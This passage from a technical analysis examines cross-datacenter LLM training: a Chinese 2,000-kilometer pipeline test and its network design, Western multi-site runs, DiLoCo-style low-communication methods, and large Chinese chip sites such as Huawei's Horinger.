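The larger batch then raised the ratio mainly by making each step longer. With 64 microbatches, the link added 4.4 seconds to a step of 210.4 seconds. That is only 0.7 seconds more than it added in the overlapped run, which had less than a quarter as many microbatches, so most of the delay seems to occur once per step, when the pipeline fills and empties.

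The white paper lists overlap as switched off for both runs with the larger batch, but this is probably a mistake. Without overlap, the link had added 7.7 seconds at 15 microbatches. Sending four times as much data should have increased that delay, but the delay fell.

The baseline speeds up from 337 to 415 tokens per second with the larger batch because the pipeline is idle for a smaller share of each step, not because of the network. A six-stage pipeline is idle for 25% of the time with 15 microbatches and 7% with 64. Scaling up the 60.7-second step on this basis predicts 209.4 seconds for the larger batch, within a second of the measured time. The close match suggests that the measurements are sound.

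### Competing traffic and reserved capacity

Competing traffic more than doubled the time per step, from 68.4 to 171.1 seconds. If the extra time was spent sending data, the training traffic moved at only 0.3 to 0.6 gigabits per second. This agrees well with the December demonstration, in which the unprotected channel fell below 1 gigabit per second.

With deterministic control, the same kind of interference added only 1.8 seconds. 周 and colleagues achieve this by combining three layers of network equipment. Optical wavelengths and fixed time slots provide channels of guaranteed capacity. Within these channels, a scheduler controls when each packet leaves, which keeps the delay steady.

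Before a job starts, the training platform sends the network each pipeline's bandwidth requirement and its limits on delay and variation. A controller first looks for a single route that meets these requirements. If there is none, it tries to combine several routes, and if that fails, it rejects the request.

The reservation has to be larger than the training traffic itself, because packet headers and resent data also take up space:

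reserved bandwidth = training traffic ÷ (useful share between gateways × useful share on the wide-area network)

If both shares are 90%, a job that sends 10 gigabits per second needs a reservation of about 12.3.

This is the white paper's most important comparison in practice, because a trunk cable normally serves many customers. But a reservation protects the training run by taking capacity from other traffic, and the white paper doesn't report how large the competing stream was or what happened to it.

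### Checking the 400-megabit result

The run on the slow link is a good check on the whole experiment because its bandwidth is known. At 400 megabits per second, the activations for one microbatch take 5.4 seconds to send. The activations for all 15 microbatches take 80.5 seconds, and the gradients take just as long to send back.

The chips did not compute during transfers in this run, so the communication time adds to the 60.7 seconds of the single-site step. The step would take about 141 seconds if activations and gradients always moved between sites at the same time, and 222 seconds if they never did. The measured time of 185.3 seconds lies between the two, as expected for a pipeline, because only activations move at the start of a step, only gradients move at the end, and both move in the middle.

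The result also shows that each set of activations crossed the link only once. In some training software, every chip in a tensor-parallel group sends the same activations to the next stage. With groups of four, sending all four copies would have taken 322 seconds in each direction, far longer than the whole step.

Overlapping computation with data transfer could not have hidden all of the delay, because the transfer alone would still have taken 80.5 seconds, for a relative efficiency of at most 75%. To keep up, the link has to deliver each microbatch in the roughly 3 seconds that a stage takes to process one. This requires about 0.7 gigabits per second each way, which is little bandwidth for a model of that size.

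周 and colleagues included this run mainly to test their scheduler. At first the scheduler checked only whether two clusters had enough free chips, and it offered the pair with the slow link as an option. After they made it check the network too, it no longer offered that pair, and the time per step returned to 68.4 seconds.

### Finding free chips at two owners

Other tests dealt with getting chips from different owners at the same time. The researchers occupied some of the H20s in one cluster so that no cluster had three free servers. The job then waited in a queue until its user allowed it to run across clusters with different owners.

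The scheduler offered a suitable pair of clusters, but the launch still failed because another job took some of the chips before the user confirmed the choice. The scheduler then offered to interrupt lower-priority work, and the training run started after the user agreed.

An agent at each cluster makes this possible by reporting the local queue to a central coordinator. The coordinator waits until every cluster can free its share of the chips before it signals any of them to interrupt other jobs. If one cluster later takes its chips back, the others release theirs too, so the chips don't sit idle. This solves much of the technical problem of joint reservations, but the clusters' owners still have to let an outside system reorder their queues and interrupt their customers' jobs.

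### Adding Iluvatar cards

For the mixed run, 周 and colleagues added four cards from the Chinese manufacturer Iluvatar to the 24 H20s. Each card has two chips, so they had 32 chips in total, arranged in four stages of eight. With overlap and the smaller batch, a step took 54.5 seconds across 2,000 kilometers.

The reported efficiency of 95.47% is the number of tokens per card per second, averaged over all 28 cards and divided by the same figure for the H20s at one site. Counting each Iluvatar chip separately would reduce it to 83.5%. Neither percentage shows how much the long link or the mixture of chips slowed training, because no run used the same 28 cards in one place.

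The shorter step doesn't prove that the Iluvatar cards helped, either. The new layout also reduced the pipeline from six stages to four, which leaves less idle time. By the same calculation that predicted the larger-batch result, the 24 H20s alone would take about 52 seconds per step if arranged in three stages of eight. This assumes that tensor parallelism works as well among eight chips as among four, which may be a little optimistic. The run shows little more than that the two makes of chip can train one model together over a long link.

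A final run trained an 80-billion-parameter model on 32 H20s in two parallel pipelines. It shows the system can handle more than one pipeline, but the white paper gives no speed for it. The listed settings can't be entirely right, because they would give each pipeline seven and a half microbatches.

### Gateways and segmented connections

Besides packet loss, RDMA struggles over long distances because a sender can have only a limited amount of unconfirmed data in transit. A limit of 4 megabytes, for example, rarely matters inside a data center, where confirmations return within microseconds. But when a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the sender can move only 4 megabytes every 20 milliseconds, or 1.6 gigabits per second, even on a much faster fiber.

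The white paper's gateways avoid this problem by confirming packets early. They handle RoCE v2, which *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes as a form of RDMA that runs over ordinary Ethernet. When a server opens a connection, the gateway at its site gives the connection its own buffer and checks the packets' sequence numbers. It requests any missing packet again and confirms the others immediately, as if they had already reached the other data center, so the server can continue sending.

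The gateway keeps a copy of each packet until it receives the real confirmation from farther along the route. On a 100-gigabit link with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, these copies take up at least 250 megabytes. If no confirmation arrives in time, the gateway sends the packet again, and after a set number of attempts it reports a fault. If the gateway itself fails, the server will not resend data that the gateway has already confirmed, even if that data never arrived, so the training job may have to restart from a saved copy.

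Gateways also deal with congestion close to where it occurs. If the network backs up inside the first data center, the local gateway signals the server to slow down. If the congestion is in the second data center, the gateway there holds packets back and reduces its sending rate. It also regularly reports that rate to the first gateway, which adjusts its rate to match.

Large jobs may need several gateways at each site. A gateway can match confirmations to packets only if both pass through it, but ordinary load balancing may send them through different gateways. The controller described in the white paper therefore assigns each group of connections to a gateway in advance.

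Zhou and colleagues describe a second method, which replaces the long RDMA connection with three shorter connections. The sending and receiving servers each have an RDMA connection to a proxy at their own site. Between the proxies, the data can travel by TCP, QUIC or another protocol that works better over an unreliable network.

The training software requests a connection to the distant server as usual, but the server it runs on redirects the request to the local proxy and attaches the original address. The local proxy contacts the distant proxy, which completes the connection to the right server. This makes the method easy to add to existing training programs, though the proxies have to convert all the data twice.

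A control center can choose between the methods according to the gateways and networks available. The white paper doesn't specify which method its tests used. *MatchRDMA* also proposes a segmented design, and it cites earlier work on relaying pause signals across long links and on controlling congestion separately in each segment.

### Were the clusters really 2,000 kilometers apart?

The white paper calls one cluster the Qingyang data center, after a city in Gansu, and another the Hangzhou data center. These cities are about 1,300 kilometers apart in a straight line, so a 2,000-kilometer fiber route between them is plausible.

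However, the network diagram looks more like a laboratory setup. A 2,000-kilometer fiber connects a central router to each of the second and third clusters, while short fibers connect the router to everything else, including the first cluster and the control cluster. Two real routes would be unlikely to have the same round length. It would be much easier to keep the equipment in one or two places and create the distance with coils or loops of fiber.

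Some evidence suggests that the named sites could have taken part. A Qingyang data company contributed to a companion white paper by 罗 and colleagues, and 周 and colleagues thank H3C, an equipment maker with a large base in Hangzhou. Neither fact shows where the 24 chips were. The white paper doesn't mention looped fiber, but it also doesn't say that the test used an installed cable between the two cities.

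Loops are common enough in such tests that engineers specify when they haven't used one. For example, 聯合新聞網's *陸光通訊技術再突破* reports that when China Telecom's research institute announced a 1,007-kilometer record for hollow-core fiber, it said the link was point-to-point, not looped.

This matters more for reliability than for the efficiency figures, as it did in China Telecom's looped trials. The tests included deliberate interference, but the white paper doesn't report how reliable a run would be over several weeks.

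### Does the press figure come from this test?

The newspaper's 98% figure very likely comes from the test in the white paper, which rounds 97.95% to "about 98%". Both sources give the same distance. The newspaper's condition of equal computing power fits a comparison between 24 chips across two sites and 24 chips at one. The newspaper also uses the white paper's term for pooling and its description of China's chips as few, mixed and scattered.

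The same people were also involved. Liu's laboratory wrote the white paper with a Jiangsu institute for future networks, where the December demonstration took place.

Neither source mentions the other. Liu's 16-second step cannot come from any of the white paper's runs, because with those settings a single microbatch would need about 18 seconds to pass through all six stages. At 214.8 seconds per step, the 500,000 steps he mentioned would take 3.4 years. He must have been describing a different setup, perhaps with more chips or a much smaller batch.

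The team may therefore have run further tests between August and December, and one of them could also have reached 98%. The two accounts are consistent on the effect of competing traffic. In the white paper, competing traffic made a step about 2.4 times as long as one with deterministic control. That ratio would add 23 seconds to a 16-second step, in line with Liu's "over 20". But until someone publishes another test, the only documented basis for the claim is a test on 24 chips. According to Developing Telecoms, China Telecom's 500-kilometer trial used over 40 times as many.

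### A system for small jobs

Testing on only 24 chips is less of a weakness here because the system is meant for companies that adapt open models on a few dozen rented chips, so the test was close to the intended size. 周 and colleagues expect a typical job to take about three days, and they think models with tens of billions of parameters are enough for everyday business.

The white paper compares training large general-purpose models to real estate, where a provider signs one big contract and earns income from it for years. Companies with smaller jobs can't justify building their own clusters, and many are reluctant to use public clouds because they don't want to send out their data or don't trust the provider. The white paper proposes a network that finds scattered idle chips and hides the details from the customer.

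At 94% efficiency, distance adds about four and a half hours to such a customer's three-day job. Splitting the job is still faster than waiting a day for three free servers in the same building. It is not faster when one data center already has enough room, as will often be the case for a job this small.

The 98% may also be less relevant to these customers than the 94%. Training on 200 million tokens of a company's own text would give the model about 400 updates to learn from with the smaller batch but only 95 with the larger one, so the company might well prefer the smaller batch.

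Liu's public goals go further than those in the white paper. In *数算融合网络技术发展研究*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend large-scale cooperation between computing centers to overcome the shortage of computing power at individual sites. We can't tell from a test with three servers whether this would work for a very large model.

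## Cross-site training outside China and methods that synchronize less often

American companies also train models across several data centers, mainly because they have trouble getting enough electricity to one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the regulation of such training, predicts that power limits will lead more developers to adopt it. Large cloud companies could carry the traffic between data centers over "dark fiber", unused cables that already run across the United States.

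These companies have better chips and more bandwidth than most Chinese operators, so their runs show what is possible when hardware is less of a constraint. They have published little about their largest runs.

### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google described the earliest well-documented case in its December 2023 report on Gemini. It trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs, its own accelerators, in groups of 4,096 called superpods. Each superpod held a copy of the model, and the copies synchronized at every step, within and between data centers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said the run used several sites and several clusters at each. Google did not disclose the distances between the sites or the capacity of the links.

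The sites that trained Gemini Ultra may have been close together. According to Patel and colleagues, three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth is about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Light takes only 0.4 milliseconds to travel 50 miles through fiber. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected the four sites to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. MegaScaler, Google's software for dividing a run among campuses in one region, also keeps all copies of the model synchronized at every step. It is not public whether Gemini Ultra used these campuses.

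OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on several clusters at once, but it did not give the distances between them, the link capacity or the number of chips. A paper on power supply that OpenAI helped write mentions training jobs that fill several data centers on the same electricity grid. Data centers on the same grid could be in neighboring buildings or, in the eastern United States, in cities over 1,000 kilometers apart.

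In May 2025 Scott Guthrie, who leads Microsoft's cloud business, said the company's long-distance AI network could carry up to 400 terabits per second and combine several data centers for one training run. That is 125 times the capacity of the link in China Telecom's 500-kilometer trial, but Guthrie's figure is presumably the total for the whole network, not for one route. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, has called training across data centers inevitable. Neither statement identifies a model that Microsoft trained this way.

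Google reported in 2023 that it had trained one generative model across several data centers, which disproves Patrick Moorhead's 2024 claim that China was the first country to do so. China might still have been the first to do it with several makes of chip.

### Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia

The most useful foreign test to compare with the Chinese ones is Nvidia's, described in *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks*. The company first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one data center. It then used the same number of GPUs, split equally between Oracle data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. The second run reached over 96% of the first one's throughput.

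A signal's round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, over twice as long as it would take through a straight 1,000-kilometer fiber. This is equivalent to sites connected by about 2,200 kilometers of fiber, so the delay was as demanding as in the test by Purple Mountain Laboratories, and this test used 128 times as many chips. Utilization fell from 51% to 49%. Because the baseline was already high, slow software cannot explain why the drop was so small.

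Nvidia used data parallelism between the sites. Each data center combined its own gradients before exchanging them with the other sites, and the software split this exchange into chunks so that it could overlap with other work.

The company did not disclose the GPU model, the link's capacity, the batch size or the length of the run, but we can estimate how much bandwidth the result required. At 2 bytes per gradient, each site has to send 680 gigabytes per step. If the GPUs were H100s and each step contained 8 million tokens, computation would take about 10.5 seconds and the long link would add 0.4 seconds. Sending all the data in those 0.4 seconds would require almost 13 terabits per second, while spreading it over the whole step would require about 0.5. The link's actual capacity was probably between these two figures.

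Nvidia's result suggests that standard synchronous training could work between the American coasts for large models on fast links, because sending the gradients takes far longer than waiting for the signal. The round-trip delay between the coasts is at least 43 milliseconds, about twice the delay in Nvidia's result. Patel and colleagues had argued that this delay would be hard to overcome.

### Training alone for many steps

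*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for sites with slow links, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging anything. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication.

All sites start a round with the same weights, another word for the model's parameters. Each trains on its own data for *H* steps with an ordinary "inner" optimizer, usually AdamW, which adapts the size of the update for every parameter. At the end of the round, each site calculates how far its weights have moved:

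change at one site = weights at the start of the round − that site's weights after *H* steps

The sites average these changes. A second, "outer" optimizer uses the average in place of a gradient to update the shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the updated weights.

The simplest outer optimizer subtracts the average change, which gives the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo works better with Nesterov momentum, which also takes earlier rounds into account:

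new momentum = 0.9 × old momentum + average change

new weights = old weights − outer learning rate × (average change + 0.9 × new momentum)

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so simple averaging would give a new weight of 0.92. With an outer learning rate of 0.6 and no momentum from earlier rounds, the formula gives 0.909. If the sites move the weight by the same amounts in the next round, the outer optimizer moves it by 0.13, because momentum has built up in that direction.

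The sites exchange data only once every *H* steps, so the average traffic falls by a factor of *H*:

average traffic, each way, per step ≈ parameters × bytes per value ÷ *H*

In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, ordinary data parallelism sends 200 gigabytes after every 6-second step. With *H* = 100, the sites send the same 200 gigabytes after 600 seconds of computation, an average of 2 gigabytes per step. On a 200-gigabit link, the exchange would take 8 seconds and relative efficiency would be 98.7%, compared with 43% for ordinary data parallelism. At 5 gigabits per second, the fastest rate that Chen and colleagues reported between cloud regions, relative efficiency would be 65% instead of 2%.

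Total traffic falls a hundredfold, but it crosses the link in occasional large bursts. If the chips wait for each burst to finish, the link needs more bandwidth than the average traffic rate would require. The table below gives simulated bandwidth requirements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The percentages are the share of time the chips spend computing.

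| Model | Time per step | Ordinary, 50% | *H* = 100, 50% | Ordinary, 95% | *H* = 100, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 0.8 s | 105 Gbit/s | 1.4 Gbit/s | 222 Gbit/s | 23 Gbit/s |
| Llama 3 405B | 26 s | 127 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s | 324 Gbit/s | 34 Gbit/s |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20 s | 324 Gbit/s | 4.3 Gbit/s | 687 Gbit/s | 72 Gbit/s |

At 50%, DiLoCo needs about 65 to 75 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, but at 95% it needs only about 10 times less. The simulation seems to let ordinary training overlap much of its communication with computation, whereas DiLoCo pauses computation to communicate.

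### Sending the model in pieces

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduces the bursts by dividing the model into fragments and synchronizing them at different times. Each fragment still crosses the link once every *H* steps, but the traffic is spread over the whole round. The sites also continue training while a fragment is in transit.

In the 100-billion-parameter example, the sites could divide the model into 100 fragments of 2 gigabytes and exchange one at every step. A fragment takes 3.2 seconds to cross a 5-gigabit-per-second link, which is less than the 6-second step. Relative efficiency could therefore approach 100% on a link where ordinary data parallelism would reach only 2%. Exchanging a fragment within each step requires at least 2.7 gigabits per second in each direction.

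By the time a fragment comes back, each site's own version has changed a little. With two sites and a delay of at least ten steps, averaging the local and returned versions worked well. With more sites, replacing the local version completely worked better, because one site's recent work matters less than the combined result.

The fragments should be about equal in size so that none requires a burst of bandwidth. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) sort the model's blocks of numbers from largest to smallest and add each to the currently smallest fragment. This splits parts of the same layer across different fragments, but it had little effect on the finished model.

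### Sending fewer bits

Sites can also send the changes in weights with less precision. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model. When they reduced the changes from 16 bits per value to 4, the prediction error rose by only 0.09%, but the average score on image tests fell from 36.6 to 34.4, although much of that drop came from a single test. With 2 bits, the prediction error rose by 32%, which would ruin a training run.

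In the running example, 4-bit values would reduce the minimum bandwidth from 2.7 to 0.67 gigabits per second. Even the slowest connection Chen and colleagues reported between cloud regions, at 1.4 gigabits per second, would be fast enough.

These two savings multiply, so it matters which ones a published figure includes. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the latest version, compares 0.84 gigabits per second for DiLoCo with 198 for ordinary training. The comparison comes from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers, with 4-bit values for DiLoCo. With 16-bit values for both methods, the paper gives 3.3 gigabits per second for DiLoCo, which is still a sixtieth of the figure for ordinary training.

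When sites pass data around in a ring, the amount each site sends also grows with the number of sites. Each sends 2 × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* times the size of the data, where *n* is the number of sites. The factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight.

### Working without waiting

In the 2023 and 2025 versions, all sites still have to finish a round together, so a failure or a slow chip at one site delays the others. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and exchanges fragments with a central program that runs on ordinary CPUs. The program can update a fragment after receiving data from a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one. If a learner fails, the others continue, and the failed one can later copy a recent state of the model from a working learner.

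The central program gives learners different weights in the average:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

A learner that processes 4 million tokens in four steps therefore gets four times the weight of one that processes 2 million in four steps. Li and colleagues used a similar method for the Shanghai laboratory's nine clusters.

When there are many learners, their changes point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out in a simple average. The average of eight such changes is about a third as long as each one. The new version averages the lengths and directions separately, which preserves the length. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

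Google tested the system on two generations of TPU. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the engineers added another 10% of variation. When every learner had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Without waiting, that share rose to 100%, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the program often updated the model with the work of only one learner. A short waiting period, during which the learners kept training, raised the score to 37.0 without losing any computing time.

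This is promising for training on a mix of Chinese chips, but the difference in speed was small compared with the differences among Chinese chips. In Li and colleagues' clusters, the fastest make of chip had more than twice the peak rate of the slowest.

The system's resistance to failures is most valuable in extremely large runs. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip fails every 26 seconds. Eight learners kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. Google's announcement compares against a weaker baseline, at 27%, which makes the improvement look larger. With 10,000 chips at the same failure rate, one would fail only about every 53 minutes, so a Chinese pool of that size would benefit much less.

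Decoupled DiLoCo can also use chips that are free for only part of a run. In one experiment, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and temporarily added four more, which cut training time by 25% with the same total computation. Ordinary data parallelism took 2% longer with the extra chips, because it had to stop while new learners copied the model and then wait for slow links. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes using idle capacity across Google's data centers as the main purpose of the research. Chinese planners also have a problem with idle chips, but those chips belong to many different owners.

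Adding a site takes more bandwidth than normal operation. A new learner needs the weights and the optimizer's records, which together are about three times the size of the weights. In the 100-billion-parameter example, they total 600 gigabytes. Copying them within one 600-second round takes 8 gigabits per second on top of the regular traffic.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a recent paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, gives up exact synchronization. The sites mix their weights only approximately, and do some of this mixing while they continue to compute. On slow links, training progressed about as well as with DiLoCo, but the experiments only went up to models of about a billion parameters.

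### The cost in model quality

All of these methods change how the model learns. The sites' copies of the model diverge during a round, and averaging them may not produce as good a model as synchronizing at every step. Relative efficiency does not measure this effect, so a run can process tokens at almost full speed and still produce a worse model.

Charles and colleagues measured the effect in models of different sizes, with *H* = 30. The table shows how much higher or lower each model's prediction error was than with ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens.

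| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.18% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and mostly shrinks as the model gets larger. At 2.4 billion parameters and above, training with two copies did slightly better than ordinary training. The outer optimizer helps explain this, because it improved the result even with only one copy and nothing to synchronize, as the first column shows.

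A company with a single large site could also use the outer optimizer, so the fairer baseline for measuring the effect of splitting a run is one copy trained with that optimizer. At 10 billion parameters, two copies had no higher error than one, and four copies had about 0.5% higher error.

An error that is 0.5% higher corresponds to losing roughly 10% of the run's computation, because in the paper's fitted curves error falls slowly as models grow, and the number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size. The 1.1% penalty for eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model corresponds to losing about 20%, even when compared with ordinary training.

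Charles and colleagues expect the penalty to keep shrinking as models grow, but their largest runs only partly support this. Their curves predict that training with four copies will overtake ordinary training above about 4 billion parameters and have an error about 0.4% lower at 10 billion, but the measured error at 10 billion was 0.29% higher. The curves also predict an error of 2.02 for ordinary training at that size, when the actual value was 2.09. Since that prediction was off by 3%, the curves are not precise enough to show whether the penalty at a trillion parameters will be half a percent or zero.

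Synchronizing less often also raises the error, though less so for larger models. The paper reports tests of intervals up to 300 steps, but the runs with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters used 30. The example with *H* = 100 therefore shows the expected traffic but doesn't establish that a large model would learn as well.

DiLoCo has an advantage for runs with many chips because it tolerates larger batches than ordinary training. In the fitted curves, eight copies of the model work best with about twice the total batch size that one copy does. Each site then processes about a quarter as many tokens per step as a single site would.

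Decoupled DiLoCo's results are also close to those of ordinary training, but less consistent. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners scored 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. With 5 billion parameters, the image score was 2.1 points lower than with ordinary training, but a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens did better with DiLoCo on both kinds of test.

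Researchers outside Google have had less success with DiLoCo. Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge that Acker, Becker and others found in a 2025 study that their own version of DiLoCo performed worse than ordinary training. The method evidently depends on careful tuning, and Google's own experiments may show it at its best.

### The largest runs

Google's longest-distance published run trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. Douillard reports that the learners communicated at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center. If it used 24 fragments, as Google's other experiments did, each fragment was about 1 gigabyte. Sending one at those rates took between 1.6 and 4 seconds, which could fit within a training step of a few seconds.

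The announcement says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The research paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth. The paper also gives no test scores for the 12-billion-parameter model.

| Run | Parameters | Copies | Tokens | Bandwidth | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
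| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 or 4 | 200 billion | Simulated | Error 0.19% lower or 0.29% higher |
| Google, eight learners | 9 billion | 8 | 141 billion | Undisclosed | Text 0.2 points higher, images 0.9 lower |
| Google, four US regions | 12 billion | 8 | Undisclosed | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Undisclosed |
| Li and colleagues | 100 billion | Up to 9 | 2.3 trillion | About 10 to 27 Gbit/s | Not tested at this size |

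The largest run in the table is from Shanghai and probably used mostly Chinese chips. Its bandwidth is calculated from the time each cluster took to send and receive the parameters, assuming 2 bytes per parameter. A Chinese laboratory has published a larger run in this area than Google has, although Google may well have done more than it has published.

Other groups have trained models over the public internet. Charles and colleagues cite work on INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. Douillard, Rush and colleagues list Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion, among variants of DiLoCo. The participants in Covenant-72B's training did not have to trust each other.

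### What is unproven at frontier scale

The careful comparisons with ordinary training used very little compute by frontier standards. The 10-billion-parameter run took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's comparison on a 5-billion-parameter model with a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²². In 90 days, ten thousand H100s could perform a thousand times as much computation as Google's comparison used. The Shanghai run was far larger, but there was no single-site run to compare it with.

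The tested models also differ from those that leading companies now train. Google tested mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion parameters in use per token, while Charles and colleagues list DeepSeek V3 at 671 billion in total. Training software for mixture-of-experts models is designed to distribute tokens evenly among the experts, but with DiLoCo each learner can do this only for its own data. That worked in Google's tests, but it may be harder with many more experts and several months of training.

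Memory is another constraint, because every learner needs a complete copy of the model, while a pipeline can divide one copy among several sites. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A trillion-parameter model would therefore fill about 250 chips that have 64 gigabytes of memory each, before counting activations. Many small Chinese data centers could not join such a run on their own, however little bandwidth it needed.

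Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold per year and is technically feasible at frontier scale. However, it finds that developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power for it this decade. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a much larger project, a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects companies to build single data centers of several gigawatts first.

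## The largest single sites built with Chinese chips

Pooling data centers only makes sense for a training run that is too big for any one of them. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, is the largest site with Chinese chips that outsiders have documented in detail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and that its computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts.

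Horinger is small by American standards. It has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, according to a report by Ben Cottier listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In August 2024, the largest single site was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size two years later.

### Huawei's data center in Horinger

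Land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023, and the first building with AI chips opened in June 2025. The table shows the site's estimated total after each opening.

| Date | Building opened | H100-equivalents | Power of computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
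| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Epoch AI dates the openings from satellite images. It counts a building as operating once the structure is complete and the images show colored streaks from the moving blades of its cooling fans. It also uses the cooling equipment to estimate roughly how much power the building can use. It combines this with company disclosures and the efficiency and availability of Huawei's chips to estimate the computing power.

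Epoch AI assumes each building is 76% full, based on the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding district. If the racks were full, the total would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes a mix of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about 76% of an H100's peak 16-bit rate, and the older 910B, which has about 38%. If the ratios are the same at 8 bits, the site holds between 107,000 and 213,000 chips, depending on the mix.

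Even Horinger may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Horinger's three operating buildings are in two zones, and Building 5 provides about half of the computing power. A training run that needed more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents would have to use more than one building, though the buildings are close together.

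The 8-bit rating also makes the site look better for training than it is. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) notes that the 910C does not natively support FP8, the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains its models. The chip can process 8-bit integers, which is useful for inference, but training on it would normally use 16-bit numbers, at half the 8-bit rate. Horinger would therefore be equivalent to about 40,000 H100s training in FP8.

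The expansion planned for 2028 would double the site's electrical power but increase its computing power by only three quarters. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to fill 76% of that space with its new Ascend 950DT. This chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations is only about half that of an H100. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI suggests that Huawei made the pieces of silicon in the new chip smaller so that fewer would contain defects. Unlike the 910C, the 950 series supports FP8, so the new building would be more useful for training than its rating suggests.

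Horinger would have 141,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, fewer than the world's largest site had in February 2025. One report mentions a second phase with up to 50 buildings, but Huawei has not confirmed it.

### DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab

DeepSeek plans to build a data center of about 1 gigawatt in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. Part of the site could open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

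Accounts of the chip order differ. The Next Web says neither the number nor the model of the chips is public. TechNode (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports an order of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. The two articles may rely on different Bloomberg stories.

An order of 160,000 chips would equal about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Horinger after its August 2026 expansion. At the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's Building 6, these chips would need roughly 280 megawatts, which fits TechNode's statement that they would use only part of the site's eventual capacity.

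DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Ulanqab would therefore be evidence that a company can gather many Ascend chips in one place, but it would not be a large training site unless DeepSeek changed its plans. The delivery schedule depends on Huawei's production, and the order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

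### Supernodes

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, so the company connects more of them in what it calls a supernode. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) explains that an ordinary server directly connects only its own chips, and that traffic to another server must pass through the CPU and the network. A supernode directly connects chips across many servers. One seller cited by China Daily claims supernodes are over 30% more efficient than ordinary servers.

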